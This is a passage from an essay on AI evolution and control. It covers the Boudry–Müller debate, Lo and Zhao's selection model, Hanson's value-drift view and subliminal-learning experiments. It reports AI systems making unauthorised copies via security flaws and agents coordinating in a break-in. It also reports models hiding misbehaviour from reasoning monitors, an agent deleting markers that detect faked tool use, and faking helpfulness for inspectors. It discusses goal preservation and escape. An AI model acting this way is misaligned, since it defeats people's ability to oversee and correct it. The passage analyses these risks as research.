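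Competition between companies needn't change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents ruin reputations. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well. Airline passengers also risk dying in a crash themselves, whereas a ruthless AI negotiator may harm people its buyer never meets, so customers alone would put less pressure on AI developers than they do on airlines.

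Other writers emphasise that the market strongly selects for AI that pleases people. Boudry quotes David Pinsof, who attributes AI's character to incentives "designed to satisfy technophobic humans" rather than to a history of violent competition. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that living things had to evolve a drive to maintain themselves because they die without constant upkeep. A language model has no such history, and its goals come from its users' prompts.

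The user ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed suggest, though, that AI can please people without serving them. Developers who select for user satisfaction could breed AI that flatters and misleads, even if no system ever escapes their control.

Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI for killing, which Boudry and Friederich would still call domesticated. This is the right distinction for the goals test, because people remain in charge of a weapon that does what a general wants, even if the results are terrible.

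### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues had already objected that the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring, because farmers select for milk or fur, which don't affect their ability to control the animal, while AI developers select for intelligence, which could affect their ability to control the AI. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only make chess moves. A general agent that becomes better at finding flaws in software also becomes better at finding flaws in the software that confines it, whether or not it wants to leave.

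They also disagree about how to describe AI models whose weights anyone can download. Müller and colleagues think that thousands of users copying and modifying a model, each for their own purposes, look more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry points out that medieval farmers also bred crops without central planning, and that breeders with different tastes produce variety instead of one dominant selfish type. That is a good reply as long as people choose every copy, but it would no longer apply if a user built an agent that chose for itself.

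Boudry then put his case in a letter to PNAS, and in July 2026 the journal published Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry*. Their strongest point is that breeders of complex AI can usually judge it only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a million uses, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 tests will find nothing wrong. At 100 million uses a day, the same system would fail about 100 times a day.

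Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders worked for thousands of years without any knowledge of genetics. That is true, but breeding has also produced mistakes, such as poisonous potatoes. A bad potato variety harmed only the people who ate it, whereas millions of identical copies of an AI could all have the same hidden fault. This strengthens the case for caution about breeding AI, although selection would favour such a fault only if it helped the system reproduce.

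Müller and colleagues say deception gives AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate human text and their future doesn't depend on whether the deception works. That seems too strong, because if flattery wins customers, the models that flatter will have more successors. Boudry is more convincing in saying that nobody has shown deceptive systems outcompeting honest ones over many generations, which a Darwinian explanation would need.

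The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the benefits lost by giving up a technology, and argues that applying it to nuclear power led to many deaths from air pollution. His objection is strongest against broad limits on AI development and weak against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because that ban would sacrifice very few benefits. Boudry supports such a ban.

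Rana and Singh joined the exchange a week later and proposed a way to decide when an AI system needs such controls. They would check whether it can start new copies of itself, whether its changes persist, how it produces variants, what makes some variants succeed, and whether it has access to tools such as web browsers and cloud computing. Developers would keep records of each lineage, meaning a line of systems that pass on weights, training data or design. No agent could obtain its own cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised, and developers could revoke any variant.

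Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but their examples are bans and requirements without numbers. Such rules may be more useful than a score, since an inspector can check whether an agent has an account with a cloud provider. They would work best for companies that cooperate, but a developer can't revoke a model that strangers have already downloaded and altered.

### Whether people could lose control of copying

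Both sides agree that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous and that controlled breeding is different. The main question is who controls the copying and whether they could lose that control.

AI systems have already taken a step in that direction. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. In their April paper, they had written that no known agent could fully self-replicate. These statements can both be true because making a copy is only part of reproducing. The copy also has to find computing power, avoid deletion and make further copies, and its descendants have to vary.

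Computing power is probably the hardest of these to obtain. A copy running on stolen machines loses them when the owner notices, and a copy that rents machines has to earn or steal the money. Small models that run on ordinary computers would have many more machines available to them than the most capable models, so the first AI systems to spread in the wild might be fairly weak. This makes the argument that danger could precede human-level intelligence important.

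Boudry thinks a release is likely to happen eventually, by accident or through malice, and that people would find the escaped systems very hard to eliminate. But he doubts they would overwhelm civilisation. Computer viruses and the software that fights them have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges that human hunters drove many large animals to extinction, but those animals had no intelligent defenders, whereas people would have well-behaved AI on their side. This argument depends heavily on the defenders' loyalty, and would be much less reassuring if they behaved like the OpenAI agents that cooperated in the Hugging Face break-in.

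Boudry estimates in one essay that a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve, and in another he speaks of millions. At one generation an hour, a population would go through nearly 9,000 generations in a year, but a million would take more than a century. Inheriting learned improvements could shorten this considerably. But escaped systems would start with the habits their breeders had given them. A commenter on one of Boudry's essays observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a 2019 review of animals and plants that went feral, domestication can be reversed, though. A malicious person could also train the docility out of an AI model before releasing it.

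People could also lose control of copying without blind evolution taking over. Boudry and Friederich expect a highly intelligent AI to design its successors deliberately, which they see as a reason to think natural selection will matter less in future. But AI systems that bred their own successors would choose the next generation's goals, and that would be much closer to a detached civilisation than stray programs spreading unchecked. In his work on value drift, Robin Hanson considers whether those goals would stay recognisably human, and Lo and Zhao model when selection would keep AI useful to people.

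### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

The biologist Paul Rainey considers a different outcome, in which people and AI stop being separate competitors. Evolution has joined independent organisms into a new kind of individual several times. For example, our cells descend from ancient microbes that merged and came to reproduce together. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that growing dependence between people and AI could lead to something similar.

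*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three possibilities. AI systems that never reproduce might still reshape human societies so much that selection acted on whole groups of people. AI lineages that reproduce might form partnerships with people. Or parents might pass AI on to their children as a normal part of growing up, so that selection acted on the combination of person and AI. Only the last two could create a new evolutionary individual, because that requires the human and the AI to reproduce as a unit.

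Such a merger would remove one reason for conflict, since neither partner could spread by harming the other. People could also lose much of their independence, as the parts of a new individual usually do. Rainey's biological examples include a worse possibility, in which cancer cells in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish have escaped the body they came from and now pass from animal to animal as separate lineages. These cells still need living hosts, however, and an AI lineage that needed people in the same way would not be detached from them.

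## The Lo and Zhao model: when selection keeps AI useful to people

In his 1863 letter to The Press, Samuel Butler hoped machines would be kind to us because they would depend on us, just as we mostly treat farm animals well because we depend on them. Machines would need people to feed them, to help produce new machines and for "setting them right when they are sick". But Butler thought they would depend on us entirely only until they could reproduce by themselves, which he expected people to help bring about. The letter ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine.

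In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when natural selection among AI systems would favour those that help people. They find that it is not enough for the systems to depend on people. A tapeworm, for example, depends on its host and still harms it. People also have to favour the systems that helped them. If people repaired all broken systems alike, a helpful lineage would spend resources on helping while its rivals shared the benefits.

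### How helping people can pay

The model's basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either uses part of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health work, or uses all of them to make more copies. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed. "Aligned" here describes only what an instance does, whatever its goals are.

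Self-directed instances multiply faster than helpful ones in a normal cycle. But instances of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a software flaw, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can hit all of them at once. If people then restore the helpful instances first, helping works like insurance because it slows growth a little in most cycles but speeds recovery after a disaster.

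| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $f$ | Share of a lineage's instances that help people |
| $p$ | Chance of a shared failure in any cycle |
| $c$ | Fraction of its resources that a helpful instance gives up |
| $m$ | Copies a self-directed instance produces in a normal cycle |
| $s$ | Targeting accuracy: people restore a helpful instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$ |
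| $h_H$ | Copies an instance gains after a failure if people restore it |
| $h_A$ | Copies an instance can produce after a failure without people |

If people repair AI but give it no other rewards, the lineage's expected growth rate is

$$I(f) = p\log\left[h_A + (1-s)h_H + f(2s-1)h_H\right] + (1-p)\log\left[m(1-cf)\right].$$

A larger helpful share raises growth after a failure, as long as $s$ is above one half, but lowers it in normal cycles. The equation uses logarithms because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, so a single cycle that reduces a lineage to zero cancels everything it gained before. The share that maximises growth is

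$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\left[(1-s) + \frac{h_A}{h_H}\right],$$

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The term $p/c$ is the value of helping as insurance. The terms in brackets reduce that value, because self-directed instances sometimes get repaired by mistake ($1-s$) and can partly repair themselves ($h_A/h_H$).

### A worked example

The following example is a simplified illustration with numbers that are not from the paper. Suppose self-directed instances double in a normal cycle, while helpful ones only replace themselves. After a shared failure, people restore every helpful instance and no others, but each self-directed instance has a chance $u$ of recovering unaided. The lineage then grows by a factor of $2-f$ in a normal cycle and $u+(1-u)f$ after a failure. Maximising expected log growth gives

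$$f^* = 2p - \frac{(1-p)u}{1-u}.$$

If one cycle in ten brings a failure ($p=0.1$), selection favours a helpful share of 20% when $u=0$, and none once $u$ reaches about 18%. The table shows the size of a lineage that starts at 1, after nine normal cycles and one failure.

| Share that helps people | Size if no self-directed instance recovers unaided | Size if 20% recover unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 102 |
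| 10% | 32 | 90 |
| 20% | 40 | 71 |
| 50% | 19 | 23 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Without self-repair, an entirely self-directed lineage grows fastest until the failure wipes it out. If a fifth of its instances can recover, it beats every other lineage.

A companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), applies the same reasoning to agents that choose between finishing a task and following a rule. A lineage in which every copy puts the task first disappears the first time its environment rewards good conduct. Some rule-following can therefore survive even if it usually slows the agents down.

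### The two thresholds

In the full model, selection favours some helpfulness only if people target their repairs accurately enough:

$$s > s_{\min} = \frac{(1-p)c\,(1+h_A/h_H)+p}{(1-p)c+2p}.$$

The lineage's capacity to restore itself, relative to what people can do for it, must also stay below a limit:

$$\frac{h_A}{h_H} < h_{\max} = \frac{(2s-1)p}{(1-p)c} - (1-s).$$

Suppose failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. Even if AI could not repair itself at all, people would have to target their repairs with about 86% accuracy to keep it helpful. With perfect targeting, Lo and Zhao calculate that helpfulness disappears once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. The incentive to help could therefore fail while AI still depended heavily on people.

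More reliable AI would also weaken the incentive. If failures were half as common in this example, selection could support a helpful share of at most 10%, down from 20%, and the required accuracy would rise to about 92%.

People can avoid this problem by rewarding helpful systems in normal times too, with money, data or hardware. Suppose the reward is a fraction $B$ of what an instance normally produces. If $(2s-1)B$ is at least $c$, selection favours lineages in which every instance helps, however rare failures are. With 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of 12.5% would be enough.

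This seems a more promising way to keep AI useful than rare disasters, and it is closer to what happens now, when models that please customers get more computing power. But pleasing customers can differ from helping them, and in a fully automated economy most customers could be other AI-run firms.

### How the dependence could end

An AI lineage could spend resources on its own repair capacity instead of on helping people. In the model, each unit spent on helping yields $(2s-1)h_H/c$ units of extra restoration. With 95% accuracy ($s=0.95$), a cost of 10% ($c=0.1$) and $h_H=1$, that is nine units. Once a unit spent on self-repair yields more than nine, selection favours self-repair alone, and the share spent on helping drops straight to zero. People watching self-repair improve slowly might therefore see little change in behaviour until the switch.

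Growth in the number of AI systems could have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, doubling the AI population halves the help available to each. A lineage that can grow without people's help therefore eventually gains nothing from being useful to them. This argument applies best to physical repairs, such as replacing burnt-out chips. Lo and Zhao note that a software patch can repair every copy at once, so people could keep supplying patches to a very large AI population.

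### Whether people would keep checking

Targeting help takes effort, because someone has to find out which AI systems really helped people. The benefits of well-behaved AI also reach people who never check, which makes checking a public good. In Lo and Zhao's model, people inherit a tendency either to check or to help AI indiscriminately. If everyone shares the benefits equally, the people who check have fewer descendants and die out, followed by helpful AI. If those who check keep some extra benefit, checking can survive, but possibly only if enough people already do it.

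Societies can change how they check AI much faster than people evolve, so human inheritance is a poor guide here. Societies can also provide public goods through means such as taxes and professional inspectors. The free-rider problem probably applies better to countries or companies, each of which might leave expensive safety testing to the others. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions could change their results.

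People could also lose the ability to check AI. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao let people keep skills that work without AI, but these skills reduce reproduction and are useful only when AI fails. If the chance of such a failure is 3% in each human generation and the skills reduce reproduction by 30%, selection maintains only a tenth of full independence. When failures are rarer, fewer people keep the skills needed to restrict AI. Accounts of gradual disempowerment describe officials losing the ability to work without AI in a similar way.

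### Why some help may not be enough

Selection can preserve some helpful behaviour and still leave people worse off every year. The model assumes that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If that influence has no upper limit, the helpful share that people need is

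$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-},$$

where $\beta_+$ is the benefit from a unit of helpful activity and $\beta_-$ is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity. If they are equal, at least half of AI activity must help people. In the earlier example, where selection supports a helpful share of at most 20%, helpful activity would need to do more than four times as much good as self-directed activity does harm. If it did less, and AI could outgrow humanity without human help, the human population would eventually shrink to nothing.

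Butler's idea holds in one extreme case of the model, where AI cannot restore itself at all and so cannot drive the human population to zero. As the number of people falls, each shared failure destroys more of the AI population. AI's harmful influence then falls, and the human population recovers. This gives some protection against extinction, but repeated collapses of both populations would not be a good outcome.

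With some self-repair, the result can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations with the same starting conditions but different random failures. In one, five failures in the first human generation held AI back long enough for the human population to grow. This strengthened the incentive to help people, and humanity flourished. In the other, there was only one failure, so AI multiplied too quickly and the human population declined towards zero. The helpful share passed the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

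### Penalties can reward the appearance of compliance

People could also restrict systems that don't help, by cutting their computing power or refusing to deploy them. This would work well if people could always tell which systems were helpful. In Lo and Zhao's example, inspectors are wrong 10% of the time. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what a self-directed system would achieve with no penalties.

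| Growth lost when inspectors judge a system self-directed | Openly self-directed | Helpful | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A 10% penalty is too weak to make helping worthwhile. At 90%, inspectors' mistakes slow helpful systems so much that fakes outgrow them. Helpful systems do best when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. In this example, cutting the inspectors' error rate to 5% would remove the upper limit, and helpful systems would outgrow fakes even under the harshest penalty. But if faking took fewer resources than helping, no penalty would favour real help.

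Lo and Zhao cite an experiment with a similar result. Researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop it.

Even when penalties did produce good behaviour, it could fade after people lost the power to impose them. Suppose helping puts an AI system at a 5% disadvantage in each AI cycle, there are 50 cycles per human generation, and people start treating all AI systems alike. The ratio of fully helpful systems to self-directed ones would typically fall to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation. The decline could be much slower if people still favoured helpful systems somewhat. In three simulations of this, it typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to the long-run level. AI could therefore behave much better for centuries than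 selection would eventually support.

### AI systems that design their successors

AI that designed its own successors could change much faster. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a second companion paper, compares how quickly populations adjust to a change in their environment. With selection alone, populations took about 145 generations to recover 99% of the growth they lost by being badly adapted. They took 22 when individuals could also pass on what they had learned, and about six when individuals could generate variants of themselves and keep the best one.

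Speed helps only if the test for "best" is right. If the test is wrong, the system reaches the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Lo and Zhao mention a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. One descendant earned a perfect score by deleting the markers researchers used to detect faked tool use.

Harris (2026) develops a more general account in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In this model, AI programs form a branching family tree in which each program designs its successors. People cannot control the designs, but they decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, which determines the program's fitness. A program's long-run success depends on the average growth of its whole line of descendants. For example, a program with a fitness of 3 whose descendants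 all have a fitness of 1 has 3 descendants after five generations, while a program with a fitness of 2 that keeps designing equally fit successors has 32.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because a program might design worse successors, which might design even worse ones. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever makes further copies of itself. Locked copies prevent the population from losing a good design. Even then, a disastrous program could appear along the way.

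Harris also considers what happens if people reward programs both for real ability and for deceiving their evaluators. If the two rewards add together and neither trait interferes with the other, evolution maximises both. This is more pessimistic than the model of penalties, in which faking puts a system at a disadvantage and helpful systems can win. If deception took effort or made a program worse at its job, the outcome would depend on the size of that disadvantage.

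Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests rather than human judgement, to reduce the pressure towards deception. That would remove the reward for charming a human judge, but agents can also cheat automated checks, as the one that deleted the markers did. Many things people want from AI, such as honest advice about a difficult decision, are also hard to score automatically.

In this theory, people control the computing power throughout, so AI can never survive without them. AI systems could therefore stop doing what people want while still depending completely on resources that people control, which is the opposite of what Butler expected.

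### What the results depend on

The insurance argument requires instances of the same lineage to behave independently, so that some help people while others multiply. If they all act together, selection favours a lineage that always helps or one that never does. In the simplified example, helping would then survive only if self-directed instances had less than about a 0.2% chance of recovering unaided, rather than less than 18%. Copies of one model share the same weights, and OpenAI's agents coordinated during the Hugging Face break-in, so full independence is doubtful.

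The model also requires people to restore AI systems because those systems helped humanity. A company that restarts a failed system may care mainly about its revenue. That motive makes little difference if the system makes money by helping people, but if it makes money by manipulating them, repairs would strengthen a lineage that manipulates people.

The model also assumes that selection plays a large part in shaping AI. Boudry disputes this because developers choose what to build. Developers who understood their systems well could keep making helpful AI even where the model predicts that helpfulness would disappear, but they would face continuing competition from cheaper systems that didn't help.

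Lo and Zhao tested how much their conclusions depend on the numbers by drawing 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative. They assumed that AI could not repair itself and that people gave no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough helpfulness for human survival in only 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%, and making four of the ranges more favourable, without the reward, raised it to 99.7%. Nobody knows which combinations are realistic, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival.

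Better data could narrow the ranges. Lo and Zhao say there is no record of the kind of shared failure their model depends on, in which every instance that nobody restores is eliminated. Companies could start such a record by logging major outages and withdrawals, which models came back, and why. Auditors could estimate targeting accuracy by giving evaluators a mix of systems whose behaviour the auditors already knew. Self-repair would be the easiest to test, by shutting down a group of agents in a sealed data centre and counting how many came back before any staff stepped in.

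## Hanson's AI descendants: values drift over generations

A lineage of AI systems could stay useful to people for a long time and still end up with very different values from those of the people who started it. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, expects this to happen without a rebellion or any single mistake, because each generation changes a little of what it inherits. He thinks values have always drifted this way between human generations, and that people should mostly accept the drift in AI.

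### AI systems as descendants

In a Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. By "genes" he means whatever parts of people shape their own behaviour and that of their descendants. For billions of years these were mostly DNA, but he thinks most human "genes" have been cultural for at least the last ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI systems many of the same traits, such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, so that they can live and work among people. AI systems that help build better ones will tend to pass these traits on. Hanson credits the phrase "mind children" to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected machines to carry on human culture without human genes.

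Hanson argues that if AI systems are humanity's descendants, it is a mistake to fear them for being strange. Evolution gave people a fear of strange and powerful rivals, but it also favours people who help their descendants, however different those descendants are. He compares AI with settlers in space, which is so much bigger than Earth that its inhabitants would one day dominate. He thinks it makes no sense to stop people leaving Earth for that reason while nobody lives in space, because the settlers would be Earth people's own descendants.

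He allows an exception for people who expect their personal descendants to be badly suited to space. With AI, that exception could cover nearly everyone, because an Earth family's grandchildren could move to Mars but couldn't become trained AI systems. A parent who worries that AI will push those grandchildren aside is favouring some descendants over others, as evolution would lead us to expect.

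### What Hanson predicts and what he recommends

Hanson predicts that AI will speed up changes that would have happened anyway. In *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that most complaints about AI are really complaints about the future. Descendants have consistently become more capable than their living ancestors, won most conflicts with them, and changed their values even when their ancestors disapproved. Hanson expects AI systems to do the same, and thinks people could prevent this only by gaining unprecedented power over their descendants.

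Hanson recommends letting AI descendants choose what they become. In Info-Tech's interview *Robin Hanson*, he says he doesn't much mind whether the future shares his cultural values. He mainly wants many more lives, about as content or meaningful as human lives have been, in a civilisation that keeps growing. His view is therefore close to that of people who welcome humanity's replacement.

Hanson's prediction could be right even if his recommendation is wrong. Parents have usually failed to stop their children's values from changing, but that doesn't show they were wrong to try.

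Hanson argues against trying to prevent value drift partly because of the power it would take. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wanted the world to slow down until someone could build AI with stable, desirable goals. In a 2012 comment on the paper, Hanson replaced "machines" with "descendants" in one passage and argued that their fears had little to do with machines. He compared their solution to totalitarianism because it would require detailed control over everything that affects values, including every team that builds AI. He doubted that this was feasible but conceded that it belonged among the options.

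The person who later reposted the comment objected that we could also call a computer virus our "child" without owing it a child's freedom. Anyone who builds an AI makes choices that affect its values, so choosing friendly values is no more like brainwashing than choosing unfriendly ones. This seems right for systems that don't exist yet, but it is less clear for an AI that already has values and objects to losing them.

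Hanson doesn't welcome every kind of change either. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he worries that human cultures now change quickly with too little selection between them, and suggests that falling birth rates are one result. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that capitalist competition would keep AI cultures better adapted. A commenter asked why people would want that, since the obvious adaptation would be to exclude people.

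### How fast values could drift

Suppose researchers ask every generation the same long list of moral questions and measure how closely its answers correlate with those of the first generation. A correlation of 1 means the same pattern of answers, and 0 means no relation. If each generation's values correlate $\rho$ with the previous generation's, and the changes are random and independent, the correlation with the first generation after $n$ generations is

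$$\rho^n.$$

With $\rho = 0.99$, the correlation falls to about 0.37 after 100 generations. That takes 50 years if an AI generation lasts six months, compared with 2,500 years for human generations of 25 years.

| Correlation with the previous generation | Correlation with the first after 100 generations | Years to fall to 0.5, AI | Years to fall to 0.5, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 7 | 340 |
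| 0.99 | 0.37 | 34 | 1,700 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 350 | 17,000 |

Nobody has measured $\rho$ for people or for AI. Using the same value for both fits Hanson's view, because he sees no reason for digital minds to drift at a very different rate once we adjust for how much faster their world would change. In an essay discussed below, he also asks why anyone should care about clock time rather than how much the creatures experience.

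One reason is that a person lives through many more AI generations than human ones. With $\rho = 0.99$, about three human generations pass in an 80-year life, and values at the end still correlate 0.97 with those at the start. In the same time, 160 AI generations pass, which bring the correlation down to 0.20. Hanson makes a similar point in his 2012 comment, that faster change creates more conflict between generations alive at the same time. So even if AI only speeds up ordinary drift, people alive now have a reason to worry about it that their ancestors didn't have.

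Drift could also be faster than the example suggests if competition pushed every change in the same direction. A hundred changes would then add up to 100 times the size of one, whereas in a simple random walk they partly cancel out and typically add up to only about ten times.

### Whether biology limits human drift

Hanson's sharpest reply to Yudkowsky and Soares also depends on how much human values can change. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he objects that their argument about the unpredictable goals of trained AI would apply equally to any descendants who changed through training or natural selection, including human ones, yet few people think their great-grandchildren will be murderous and joyless.

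He also doubts that happiness is as rare among possible minds as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, or that all our influence over AI must come at the start. People might instead have a long time to observe AI systems and reward the behaviour they like.

The comparison with human descendants works only if human values are about as changeable as AI values. Critics say they aren't, because every human generation starts with much the same brain and body. People have changed their religions and politics many times, but they still care about food, friends, status and their children. An AI need not share any of these concerns. Hanson sees much less difference, because culture makes people quite pliable too.

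The drift example can include a fixed biological part. Suppose biology accounts for a share $b$ of the variation in people's answers and never changes, while the rest drifts as before. The correlation after $n$ generations is then

$$b + (1-b)\rho^n.$$

If $b$ is one half and $\rho$ is 0.99, the correlation after 100 generations is 0.68 rather than 0.37, and it never falls below 0.5. Shared biology could therefore make a large difference in the long run, although genetic engineering might weaken it.

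Human writing could anchor the values of AI systems if each generation learned from it directly, rather than only from its predecessors. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats training on AI output as genetic drift, in which rare knowledge disappears by chance unless developers add real data in each generation. Minority values could disappear in the same way. If one in 10,000 of a model's outputs expresses an unusual moral view, and its successor learns from 10,000 outputs chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that none of those outputs expresses the view.

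### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Hanson's position in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. People fear future AI more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to kill everyone or overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless.
2. Neither belief is true.
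3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary partiality towards our own group, or "othering" the AIs.

Carlsmith thinks the argument depends on the second step. Hanson supports it partly by saying that AI systems will resemble people, because developers will design them for roles people now fill, and because laws and social pressure will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. An AI could fit smoothly into the economy without having human-like values, and laws might not restrain AI systems that held most of the hard power.

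Hanson also argues that future humans will differ from us more than we expect, and not because they have reasoned their way to better values. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by the modern world if they thought it over. But if Hanson is right, and human values would drift until our descendants created a world worthless by our standards, Carlsmith says that anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to exert more control over human values, rather than less over AI.

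Carlsmith thinks that asking whether we are glad the Greeks didn't fix our values is a poor way to judge changes in values, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. Even creatures that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they hadn't fixed our values. If a good argument could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But this defence of change works only if values changed for good reasons, which Hanson mostly denies.

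Carlsmith wants to leave room for values to change in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later generations care about. He answers the charge of partiality well, since a person can dislike human and AI drift for the same reason and still worry more about AI drift because it could happen within decades. He leaves open who would decide which changes deserve endorsement.

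### How AI could freeze values instead

AI could also stop values from changing at all. Rulers and parents have never managed this for long, partly because they die and their children grow up among other people. But a computer can copy a model's weights exactly. A government that wanted its AI judges to have the same values in 1,000 years could keep restoring them from the same file.

Improved successors are harder to control because they can't be exact copies. For values to keep a correlation above 0.9 with the first generation's over 100 generations, each generation's values must have a correlation of about 0.999 with those of the previous one. Over 1,000 generations, the required correlation rises to about 0.9999. A small improvement in how faithfully each generation passes on its values could therefore prevent most of the drift.

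AI systems might want to prevent drift themselves. An agent with a goal usually has a reason to keep that goal from changing, because a later version that wanted something else would be less likely to achieve the original goal. Omohundro described this as one of the motives AI systems would share. To act on it, though, an AI must be able to give its successors the goals it chooses, which is the problem Agent-4 has to solve in *AI 2027*.

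*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists value lock-in and AI takeover among the grand challenges of rapid AI progress. Some values might also persist without anyone planning it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for current models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. OpenAI, by contrast, intends its written specification to cover no more than the next three months.

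AI values could drift first and be locked in later. If they drifted for 50 years at the rate in the main example, and the systems then learned to protect their goals, the systems would preserve values that correlated only 0.37 with the original ones. People would have had decades to correct the drift, but would lose the chance once the systems could protect their goals.

### What models inherit from each other

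Developers often train one model on another's output, so researchers can test how faithfully traits pass between them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiments, from 2025. Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then used the lists to train a "student" that started as a copy of the same original model. When they asked the student its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats.

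Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Learning to reproduce those numbers shifts the student's activity in the same direction. Models with different origins represent concepts differently, so the trait doesn't pass between them.

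Successive commercial models can share a base model. The Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on GLM-5.2's base model and improved the new model mainly through more post-training, according to TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* (2026).

More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student, but they weaken. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that tried to cheat in every game of chess against a computer opponent. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another test, a teacher counted letters correctly 95.2% of the time, and training on its answers to unrelated questions raised its student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

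In both cases the student closed about half the gap between the original model and the teacher. If every generation passed on half of a trait, only about 3% would remain after five generations. Traits can also change as they pass from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's, which is closer to drift than to simple fading.

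This may not matter much outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, a form of training that takes less computing power and adjusts a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. The effect also depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched and in 13% when there were none, compared with 9% before training. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA for their students.

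*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of drift. The researchers used the same model as teacher and student. The teacher receives an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent", and the student learns to respond as the teacher would, but without the cue. The updated student then becomes the next teacher. The researchers repeated this process on 20 harmful requests that the models at first refused or answered safely.

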